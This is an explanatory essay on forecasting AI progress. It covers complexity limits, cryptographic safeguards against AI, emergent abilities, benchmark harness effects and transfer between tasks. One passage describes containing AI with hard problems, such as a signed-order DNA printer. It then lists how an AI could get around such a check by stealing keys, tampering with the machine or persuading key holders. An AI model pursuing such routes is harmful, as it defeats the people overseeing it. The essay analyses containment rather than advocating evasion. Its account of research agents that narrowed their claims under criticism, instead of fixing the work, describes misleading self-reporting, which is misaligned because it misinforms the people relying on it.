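Estimates of a task's difficulty can fail when they assume methods will stay the same, as happened with RSA-129, a 129-digit number published in 1977 as a public factoring challenge. In a comment on *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom*, a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong, the user JoshuaZ recalls an estimate that factoring it would take about 10¹⁵ years at a billion operations a second. A team factored it in 1994, using a much better algorithm and many computers. AI systems have since become strong enough at mathematics to look for such algorithms themselves.

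### Safeguards built from hard problems

Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI laboratory, wants people to use these limits to contain AI. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026), he argues that nobody can prove what a superintelligent machine could or couldn't do, because "intelligence" has no mathematical definition. Hardness does have one, and it applies to the problem rather than the solver, so greater intelligence doesn't help if no efficient method exists.

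Adams therefore suggests that anyone who wants to put obstacles around AI should build them from hard problems, as cryptographers do. He also expects AI to run into many hard problems that nobody designed, just as people do. He uses this to argue against extreme measures such as banning AI research, which he thinks rest on intuitions about intelligence. He concedes that he has no precise way to turn cryptography into AI safety, and that P ≠ NP is unproved.

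The proposal works best for controlling access to something specific. For example, a company could program a DNA-printing machine to accept only digitally signed orders, and keep the signing key on a computer with no network connection. An AI that couldn't forge signatures would have to steal the key, tamper with the machine or persuade a key holder to sign. This wouldn't make the AI safe, but the company would know what to guard.

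The argument is weaker as a general claim about AI. Adams illustrates hardness with NP-complete problems, which might be hard only in rare cases. NP-complete problems would also be common in Heuristica or Pessiland, but an engineer there couldn't build a secure lock from them. His claim that natural problems will restrain AI also requires the tasks that matter for an AI's goals to be hard in the cases it encounters.

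### Do real tasks need exact answers?

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern breaks the broader argument into steps:

- Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve belong to difficult classes such as NP-hard problems.
- Agents can solve such problems only when they are small, so the best agent will handle only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
- Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
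- Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

Gwern disputes every step. Hardness results usually concern methods that always find the exact best answer, which most users don't need. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city and returns to the start. It is NP-hard, and with 85,900 locations the number of possible routes has more than 380,000 digits. Researchers have nevertheless found the best route for a problem of that size. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the optimum. A delivery company would gain almost nothing from a better route than that.

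An agent can also change the problem to an easier one. A warehouse robot that struggles to recognize its surroundings can follow barcodes on the floor. And complexity classes leave out constant factors, so two agents whose running times grow at the same rate can still differ a thousandfold in speed.

Small advantages can also add up. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading program in 2016. The standard rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)), or 0.94 points a game. If that is treated as a 94% chance of winning each game, Komodo has a 99.8% chance of winning a best-of-five match. Komodo can't calculate chess to the end, but to beat a person it only has to choose better moves.

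The writer Ramez Naam tried to apply complexity arguments to self-improving AI. He argued that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its designers could build a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. (If the designers are at level 1 and the AI is at level 2, the successor would be at level √2, or about 1.41, which is about 70% of 2.) Gwern replies that the AI could at least copy itself, and that the calculation assumes fixed computing power, although a capable system could acquire more.

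Paul Christiano had reached a similar conclusion in 2010, in the discussion under *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom*. He offered to bet his life against a dollar that P ≠ NP, but did not think this would make it hard for an AI to improve itself rapidly. He also thought that breaking RSA was about the least threatening thing a reasonably intelligent system could do. JoshuaZ, who put the chance that P ≠ NP at 97%, challenged his confidence. Christiano agreed he had been overconfident, mainly because he and most other computer scientists might be completely mistaken about the subject.

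These replies refute the claim that complexity will keep AI weak in general. However, a commenter on LessWrong discussing *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that complexity is still a decent guide when applied to approximate answers in typical cases. Some problems may be hard even to approximate, as the Unique Games Conjecture implies, but the conjecture concerns only the worst case.

Most of Gwern's replies also don't apply to codebreaking. A delivery route slightly longer than the shortest one is still useful, but with a good cipher, a key with one wrong bit produces nonsense. Cryptographers choose problems whose typical cases seem hard and discard ciphers with exploitable patterns, whereas nobody designs delivery routes to be difficult. An attacker therefore has to find a new method, exploit a mistake in how somebody built the system, or get the message another way.

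### Going round the cipher

Gwern and lazygraduatestudent, a Reddit user who studies complexity theory, debated how much it matters if an attacker can bypass the cipher. lazygraduatestudent imagined two people who throw away their computers and communicate over a wire between devices that contain only a text editor and RSA, and argued that a superintelligent AI would have to break RSA or gain physical access to a device to read their messages. Gwern accepted that an AI couldn't find an AES key by brute force, but suggested that it could send a drone to pick up the radio signals or typing sounds from a keyboard.

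The documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA) support Gwern's point. The agency tapped private cables that carried unencrypted data between Google's data centres, and planted hardware in computers on their way to customers. But lazygraduatestudent concluded that the NSA went to such trouble because it couldn't break the mathematics behind the encryption.

An attacker who can't break a cipher can still get the message by physical means or deception, but the defender may be able to prevent or notice that. How much this helps depends on the attacker. A commenter under *10 quick takes about AGI* expects that even a superintelligence couldn't break some ciphers, but asks why that would matter if it could take both the owner and the computer apart. Doing so is a different task from breaking the cipher, so a forecast that AI won't break AES can be correct even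 if AI steals every AES key in use.

### Four kinds of limit

People describe many tasks as impossible for AI, but the reasons differ, and so does the chance that the limit will last.

| Kind of limit | Example | Does it bind every AI? | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | Telling, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop | Yes | Nothing, though many particular cases are easy |
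| Conjectured | Factoring very large numbers on an ordinary computer | Only if the conjecture is true | A new algorithm |
| Physical | Trying 2²⁵⁶ keys one at a time | Yes, for that method and type of machine | A different method or type of machine |
| Informational | Reading a message without data that its meaning depends on | Yes, until it gets the data | The missing data |

The firmest limits are those that have been proved, such as the proof that no program can always tell whether any given program will stop. If such a program H existed, a programmer could write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. H would be wrong about D, so H can't exist. Mathematicians call such a question undecidable, and no increase in intelligence or speed will change the result. But its practical effect is limited, because an AI can still analyze most ordinary programs,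 and when it writes its own software it can use a simple form that is sure to stop.

Conjectured limits include the security of RSA and AES and the belief that P and NP differ. They apply equally to AI and people if they are true, but a person or an AI could still disprove one at any time by finding a better algorithm. A forecaster should therefore treat them as well tested but unproven, and trust some more than others. A fast method for factoring would break RSA and leave many other ciphers intact, but a fast method for an NP-complete problem would break nearly all of them.

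Physical limits depend on the machine. At room temperature, a conventional computer must use at least about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules to erase one bit of information. If it erases just one bit for each key it tries, searching through 2¹²⁸ keys takes about 270 terawatt-hours, or roughly 1% of the world's yearly electricity. Real computers use vastly more, but the theoretical minimum is not enough to put a 128-bit key out of reach. Searching for a 256-bit key would take at least about a trillion times the energy that the Sun will emit in its lifetime.

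A new type of machine can change which tasks are out of reach. The mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer, which uses the physics of very small particles to calculate, could factor numbers in polynomial time. RSA is therefore safe only until somebody builds a large enough quantum computer. Quantum computers threaten AES much less, because the best known general quantum search needs about the square root of the number of trials that an ordinary search needs. That would reduce the security of a 256-bit key to about 128 bits.

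Informational limits apply when the answer isn't in the data. The clearest case is the one-time pad, a cipher with a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. If the message is a five-letter word, one key decrypts it to HELLO, another to LATER, and every other five-letter word has a key that is just as likely. An attacker with unlimited computing power could list all the possibilities but couldn't tell which was right, so the one-time pad is secure in all five of Impagliazzo's worlds. Sharing a key as long as every message is impractical, so most people use ciphers with short keys and rely on the conjecture that these are hard to break.

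Prediction is often limited by information too. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow quickly. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because the smaller error would reach its old size after about ten doublings. As with a longer key, a huge improvement brings only a small, fixed gain. Lazygraduatestudent suspects that an AI may have similar trouble predicting how the world will react to its political moves.

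*Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization* adds two related results. For many systems, the only way to find a future state is to simulate every step leading to it, and learning a pattern takes a minimum number of examples however good the learner is. Forecasters cannot tell in advance from either result which real tasks are affected. Biologists long considered predicting a protein's folded shape extremely hard, until DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to do it well for many proteins from examples that laboratories had already collected.

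Gwern answers the argument that chaos limits prediction with a remark attributed to John von Neumann, that people will predict stable processes and control unstable ones. An AI that couldn't forecast a crowd's behaviour might still influence it. But control affects only the future, so it can't recover an encrypted message if somebody has destroyed the only copy of the one-time key.

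## Are sudden jumps in the ability or in the measurement?

A model's test score can rise suddenly because its ability jumped, or because its ability improved gradually and the scoring method registered almost none of the improvement until the end. People who expect sudden bursts of progress tend to favour the first explanation, and people who expect even progress tend to favour the second. If the improvement was gradual, a better test could have detected it earlier and given forecasters more warning.

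### The claim of emergent abilities

An emergent ability is one that seems absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of these abilities from earlier research. Many of the tests gave a model a few worked examples and then a new question to answer. The paper plotted scores against the number of arithmetic operations used to train each model. On an emergent task, scores stayed close to random guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then rose well above it.

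The table shows where some of these abilities first appeared. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model.

| Ability | Model family | Training operations | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| Answering exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
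| Telling whether a word means the same in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |

The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on the Word in Context benchmark. Its developers suspected the model's design or its training objective and suggested trying a different kind of model. That turned out to be unnecessary, because Google later beat chance with PaLM, which had the same general design but about eight times as much training computation.

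Some of the apparent suddenness comes from gaps in size between the models researchers tested. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), gives the example of three-digit addition, on which models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80%. The largest model was more than 13 times the size of the next, so these scores can't show whether accuracy rose steadily or all at once between those two sizes.

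Wei and colleagues also saw that the scoring might be partly responsible for the sudden jumps. On six emergent tasks, they checked how much probability the models gave to the correct answer. That probability rose with model size even among small models whose ordinary scores were no better than chance.

### How all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this suspicion into a theory that they could test. Suppose a task has L steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and it receives credit only if every step is right. If errors are independent, then

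chance of full success ≈ p^L

For a task with 30 steps, the formula gives these results:

| Success rate per step | Average steps right out of 30 | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 24 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 27 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 28.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 29.7 | 74% |

When a model's success rate per step rises from 0.90 to 0.99 on the same tasks, its score with partial credit goes up by a tenth, while the number of tasks it completes goes up more than 17-fold.

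A small test makes the jump look even sharper. A model with a success rate of 0.80 per step completes about one task in 800, so on a test of 100 tasks it has an 88% chance of completing none. In that case, the researchers would record a zero and might conclude that the model had no ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried this on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they gave credit only for a completely correct answer, accuracy on the longer answers jumped at the largest size. When they rescored the same answers by how many digits or other pieces of text needed correcting, the improvement became gradual. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance.

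Schaeffer and colleagues next looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tests. At most 5 of its 39 main scoring methods showed any sign of emergence, and two all-or-nothing methods accounted for over 92% of the claimed cases. That percentage is hard to interpret alone because it depends on how many tests use those two methods. Stronger evidence came from Google's LaMDA models, whose jumps disappeared when the researchers switched to a score based on the probability of the right answer. The researchers also deliberately created jumps in networks that recognized handwritten characters. These networks improved smoothly with size, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when they got credit only for several correct answers in a row.

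Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that every jump is an illusion, and they acknowledged that errors are not independent. Anyone who forecasts with the formula therefore needs to know how the errors are spread across tasks as well as how many there are. If a model gets 80% of steps right on half of its tasks and 100% on the other half, its average is 90%, but it completes about 50% of the tasks instead of the 4% that the formula predicts.

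### Jumps that remain under gradual scoring

Berti and colleagues think the evidence that sudden jumps are a mirage created by the measurement is weaker than it looks. They argue that partial credit can reward answers that are badly wrong. If a model gives 2,724 as the sum of 4,237 and 5,487, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is 7,000 too low. They also object to the threshold that Schaeffer and colleagues used on BIG-Bench, where a jump counted only if the total rise was more than 100 times the typical step between models. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not count, because the ratio is only 8.5.

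Another of their counterexamples is less convincing. They cite a 2022 finding by Jacob Steinhardt that French-to-English translation improved suddenly even under BLEU, a score that gives partial credit for matching phrases. But Schaeffer and colleagues show that BLEU can turn a small change in the error rate into a large change in the score.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) offers better evidence, from more than 30 models trained on the same text. It compares them by their pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. On eight of the twelve sets of tasks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, exam questions and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese, models of every size scored no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

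Du and colleagues repeated the analysis of the exam questions with gradual scores, including the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The threshold remained, but scores rose gradually after it, without a jump. The loss value of 2.2 doesn't carry over to other models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer splits that text into pieces.

A threshold is less alarming if researchers can see it coming. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to do this for some tasks. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of one task. They noticed that a fine-tuned model begins to improve on the task at a higher loss, meaning at an earlier stage of general training, than a model that only reads a few examples in its input. They describe the scores with this formula:

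score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

- L is the model's pre-training loss.
- E is the loss at which the score starts to rise.
- A is how fast the score rises after that.
- B is the score a model gets by guessing.

More fine-tuning examples raise E. Snell and colleagues measured E for different numbers of examples, fitted a curve, and extended it down to the few that fit in an ordinary prompt. This gives the point at which a model should be able to do the task without fine-tuning.

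They fitted the curve to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model that were at or close to chance on the tasks, then checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. It worked for all four tasks. They measured advance warning by how much more training computation was needed to reach the threshold. The most they could get was 4.3-fold for MMLU, 3.9-fold for school mathematics, 2.3-fold for judging grammar and 1.9-fold for common-sense questions. If developers increased training computation fourfold each year, this would give between about six months and a year of warning, depending on the task.

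The method needs correct examples to train on, so it can't be used directly for a task nobody has done yet, such as proving an open conjecture. Snell and colleagues also don't know why it works. Fine-tuning might speed up a change inside the model, or it might bring out an ability that was already there.

### The same model, trained many times

Chance may also cause jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models that differ only in their random seed, which determines their starting values and the order of their training data. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that had not. The same experiment could show a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on which seed the researchers plotted.

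Suppose every model scores either 90% or 10%, and the share scoring 90% at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score then rises evenly, from 18% to 34%, 50%, 66% and 82%. But someone who trains only one model of each size might get scores of 10%, 10%, 10%, 90% and 90%, and report that the ability emerged at the fourth size.

Berti and colleagues describe the experiments, in which researchers trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on counting and addition. The researchers also reset part of two existing language models and retrained each one with 80 different seeds. The two groups still appeared on exam questions when the researchers used a gradual score, so the scoring hadn't created them.

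This result partly reconciles the two explanations. The probability of success changes smoothly with size, as people who expect even progress would predict, but each model either learns the task or doesn't. A company that can afford to train its largest model only once sees just one of the possible outcomes. However, the experiments used small models, and the effect may be weaker in models trained on far more data.

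Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis in which Sun and Wang looked for sharp transitions on twelve benchmarks, across two sets of 1,186 and 4,569 models, and found none. But if different models jump at different sizes, averaging over thousands of them would produce a smooth curve even if every one had jumped.

The survey's best example of a real transition is a 2025 experiment by Gu and colleagues, who mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. When the biographies made up less than a certain share of the mixture, a model memorized almost nothing from them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above that share, it began to learn them. The loss, which reflects small improvements, also changed sharply. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity, which training uses for whatever reduces errors most. If they are right, a developer could cause a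 jump by changing the training data, without making the model larger.

### Why a gradual improvement can still matter suddenly

A jump in completed tasks can be important even if every step improves smoothly, because people often need the whole task done. Snell and colleagues point out that in many practical and policy decisions, the measure people care about may be all-or-nothing.

Suppose an employer can pay a person $20 to complete a 30-step expense claim. An AI attempt costs $1, checking it costs $4, and a person has to redo the claim if the AI gets it wrong. The average cost of using the AI is then $5 plus $20 times its failure rate. At a success rate of 0.90 per step this is about $24, and at 0.95 it is nearly $21, so the employer is better off without the AI. At 0.96 the cost is about $19, and at 0.99 it is about $10. The employer switches to the AI when the success rate per step passes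 roughly 0.955, although nothing unusual happens to the model there.

The change comes earlier when a program can recognize a correct answer, because the AI can try again until it succeeds. With 100 independent attempts, a model that gets 80% of steps right has about a 12% chance of completing the 30-step task at least once. At 90%, the chance is about 99%. This may be one reason scores on checkable tasks have risen so quickly, although real attempts often repeat the same mistake.

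The same arithmetic connects reliability to task length. A model with a 1% error rate per step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. If the error rate halves to 0.5%, that length doubles to 138 steps. Time horizons could therefore keep doubling while the success rate per step rises only from 99% towards 100%, a change that would be barely visible on a chart of single-step accuracy.

### What a harness can add

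GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 came out on the same day, so no improvement in the model can explain the difference. The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model retains between moves. With the neutral harness, it retains only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the history when it gets too long.

Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts, also differed between the two headline scores. ARC Prize tested both harnesses at several settings:

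| Reasoning effort | Neutral harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The adapted harness raised Astra's score over the neutral one by 36 points at maximum reasoning effort and by 45 at high effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored higher in the adapted harness with no reasoning effort than in the neutral one with maximum effort.

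Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-5.6 Sol got its score in the neutral harness, where Astra's best was 62.7%. Using the same harness for both models reduces the gap from about 92 points to about 55, so Astra was much better, but the published comparison overstated the improvement.

OpenAI had already looked into the low score in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness at the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew beyond 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the record instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in a higher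 score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed a similarly large effect.

Which score to use depends on the question. ARC Prize keeps the neutral harness so that companies can be compared fairly, and it now publishes both results. The adapted harness is the better guide to what a customer can do with Astra, since customers get its memory features too. A trend over time has to be measured under constant conditions. Otherwise, a switch to a better harness will look like rapid progress in the models.

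### Discontinuities in other technologies

If sudden jumps were common in other technologies, a forecaster would have more reason to expect them in AI. The research group AI Impacts looked into how common they are. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above what the past trend would suggest. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any mental task a person can.) A discontinuity's size is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier pace. In 2007, for example, chess programs made slightly more than five years' worth of progress in a single step.

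AI Impacts concluded that jumps of more than about ten years' progress are rare on measures that people care about. It had verified around five and knew of several other likely ones, but had not finished its investigation. This early count supports "rare" only loosely, because estimating a frequency also requires the number of trends the cases were drawn from. AI Impacts also had to judge how to extend each past trend.

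The count leaves out cases where a measure starts at zero. Otherwise, the first scooter of a new brand would count as infinitely many years of progress, because it takes the number of such scooters from zero to one. This matters for AI because many of the most striking jumps are on tasks where earlier systems scored zero. The low rate of jumps in other technologies is therefore a better guide to jumps in a running index of ability than to the first success on a particular task.

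By this measure, recent jumps in AI are small. GPT-6 Astra's lead on Epoch's index was worth about four months of progress. Its result on ARC-AGI-3 in the neutral harness was about 33 points above the previous best, but scores had risen by about 30 points in the four months before that, so the step was worth a little over four months at that pace. When a field is moving fast, a large change can equal only a few months of earlier progress and still be sudden for a government that needs two years to write a law.

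AI Impacts also considered the argument that uneven skills could lead to sudden progress. A self-driving car needs many abilities before it is safe on any road, and by the time the last one is good enough, the others may be far better than a human driver's. Bicycle safety, for example, might then improve abruptly when the cars become common. AI Impacts replied that the same should happen whenever one kind of system replaces another, but large discontinuities seem to be rare. It added that people can usually adopt a new technology for part of a job first, which spreads the change over time.

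### How to tell the two apart

Researchers can look for several kinds of evidence when a score jumps:

| Check | Result if the measurement jumped | Result if the ability jumped |
|---|---|---|
| Rescore the same answers with partial credit | The rise becomes gradual | The rise stays sharp |
| Give weaker models many more questions | They do slightly better than chance | They stay at chance |
| Run older models in the new harness | They improve about as much as the new one | They remain far behind |
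| Test models of sizes in between | Their scores fill the gap | The gap remains |
| Train the same model with several seeds | The results are close together | Some succeed and others fail |
| Study the model's internal workings | The same mechanism becomes more accurate | A new mechanism appears, and disabling it removes the ability |

The partial-credit check works only if the new score measures something useful. If a proof has 99 correct lines and one that assumes the conclusion, counting correct lines hides the real difficulty. Researchers should also choose the score before they see the results, because if they try enough scoring methods, they can probably find one that makes almost any curve look smooth or sharp.

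Looking inside a model could provide the most direct evidence. According to Berti and colleagues, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argued in 2025 that charts of scores cannot show whether an ability is emergent. They want researchers to find an internal mechanism that explains the new behaviour without reference to every parameter. Researchers have begun to find such mechanisms for a few abilities, but Berti and colleagues say that most of the 137 emergent abilities on Wei's list have not been tested this way.

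Outsiders can often run the first three checks on a commercial model if the developer still offers the older versions. The other checks usually need access that only the developer has. For Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, the public evidence is enough to separate the effect of the harness from the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI would have to test the versions of the model it saved during training to find out whether that improvement was gradual or sudden.

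## Do gains on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks?

Developers train models heavily on mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. Transfer is improvement on one kind of task that comes from training on another. Transfer is strong if training a model on proofs and code also makes it much better at planning a research project or running an office.

People who expect even progress predict strong transfer, so that gains in mathematics and code will also improve weaker areas and close the gaps. Those who expect uneven progress think transfer will be weak and work that is hard to mark will lag behind. The gaps could also close without transfer if developers trained models directly on every kind of task. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether an improvement came from transfer or direct training, as well as how large it was.

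### Time horizons in different kinds of work

METR first measured time horizons on software and research tasks. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to other fields, using nine existing benchmarks and estimates of how long people take to complete their tasks.

| Kind of task | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competition mathematics and science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
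| Using a computer's screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla's software) | Measured differently, by time between failures | About 20 months |

Both sides can find support when two kinds of task improve at the same rate from different levels. Suppose the horizon is 100 minutes in software and 2 minutes in computer use, and both double every four months. After 20 months they are 3,200 minutes and 64 minutes. Computer use stays a little under two years behind, so a forecaster can take the software trend and shift the dates, as the even view suggests. But the software horizon is still 50 times as long, and the gap has grown from 98 minutes to 52 hours. If gains in software carried over strongly to computer use, computer use should have caught up.

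Driving fits the uneven view better. If two horizons start equal and one doubles every 4 months and the other every 20, the first will be 16 times as long as the second after 20 months.

The comparison is a weak test of transfer because almost all of these tasks are checkable. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, so reinforcement learning can easily improve models' performance on them. The scores might have risen together only because developers trained models on all of these skills. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that the benchmarks mostly leave out. METR also compared too few fields with short horizons to tell whether such fields catch up or stall.

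Computer use has improved much since then, but Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed only a small share of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, which suggests that its horizon there was still under 1.6 hours, the length of a typical task. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks. The gap was therefore still at least sevenfold, although OSWorld 2.0's strict marking may account for some of it. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

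### One ability, or many that rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, as we would expect if transfer is strong. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put models in the same order and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so a change of subject made little difference. Epoch AI notes that a wide range of release dates raises some of these correlations, much as it strengthens the general factor in the index.

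Burnham's analysis for Epoch AI, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, used principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sums of scores that account for as much of the variation between models as possible. The best single sum captured about half the variation. It gave every benchmark listed a positive weight, and the weights were similar, as one would expect from a general ability. The analysis identified "Claudiness" as a second dimension.

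The second component was only borderline significant. It gave positive weights to tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights to tests of video, visual reasoning and very hard mathematics. The five highest scorers on it were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Burnham filled in many missing scores from the results of similar models, which may have made the pattern look more regular than it was.

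Other researchers have found different numbers of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* cites a 2023 study that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another from the same year that found only one. The blog argues that such studies need a set of tests that covers most of the relevant abilities, and that psychologists took decades to assemble one for people.

Even a perfect correlation between scores on different tasks wouldn't prove that gains on one carry over to another. Burnham describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs many tasks, and raising it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on each. Suppose a company has separate teams for mathematics, code and images, and each team raises its own score by ten points a year. The scores will rise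 together even though no team's work helps the others.

Burnham takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and on tasks where a model acts on its own, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Heavy spending on specialized training data also suggests a contingent world, since developers would need less of it if skills transferred freely. In such a world AI could still improve on almost everything, but developers would have to pay for each improvement, so broad progress would continue only while they kept investing.

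### Two attempts at open-ended research

AI research is useful for studying transfer because it combines checkable engineering with judgments that are hard to check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was built for. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the people who had spent months on each question graded the results.

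The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, extra computing power for experiments, and access to the web. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with human help on only one bug in the harness. Before the test, eleven collaborators answered a question about whether the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, and nine expected that they would.

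The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own. But the agents tested those ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and dropped them too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways to detect changed data, failed, and argued that no method of that kind could work.

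The agents also responded badly to criticism. AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agents' own review process never accepted a draft. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of trying the new approach they needed. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

This suggests that engineering skill had not come with comparable research judgment. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw most of the same failures, so the first harness was probably not the main cause. GPT-5.6 Sol did clearly improve on the earlier attempt in one way, by finding and using a real dataset that had changed over time.

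Both papers broke a nine-page limit, which a simple program could have checked, so not every failure came from research being hard to judge. The agents also had to produce a paper, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results. Nobody gave a human researcher the same question and six days, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the shortfall came from the short deadline.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research. The experiment measured research ability only once, in mid-2026, so it can't show a trend.

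It also suggests how the gap might close. If AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts as a training signal, which would make research more like a checkable task. But both papers were poor, so the reviewers may reject good papers too.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's records of its own staff's work cover far more tasks. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technologist Ramez Naam used the company's September 2026 figures to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He notes that OpenAI's models completed only 86% of tasks under 15 minutes without human help. He estimated that their time horizon at 80% reliability was roughly 15 minutes for January to July, and July was much like the other months. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of three hours at the same reliability.

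A November update complicates his reading. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that, from March to October, the share of tasks agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

A rough calculation with METR's formula shows how both accounts could be right. If the typical task lengths in the two groups are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Agents became much more likely to complete long tasks but only slightly more reliable on short ones. The 80% figures are less certain because they come from extending the curve well below the task lengths in the data.

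Failures that have little to do with ability could lower the 80% horizon. If one request in ten is unclear or runs into a broken tool, an agent must succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adjusts for such problems and gets 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. Forecasts that convert Epoch's index into METR horizons give figures 33 and 41 times as long.

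These ratios probably exaggerate how poorly gains transfer. METR bases its task lengths on generally skilled people, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for the full tenfold difference would leave gaps of about threefold and fourfold. The forecasts also extend METR's trend to models whose horizons METR has not measured.

According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that changes in what researchers delegate create another uncertainty. Success rates would rise without any improvement in the models if staff learned to avoid tasks the agents do badly, and would understate the improvement if staff began delegating harder work.

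The results also varied widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

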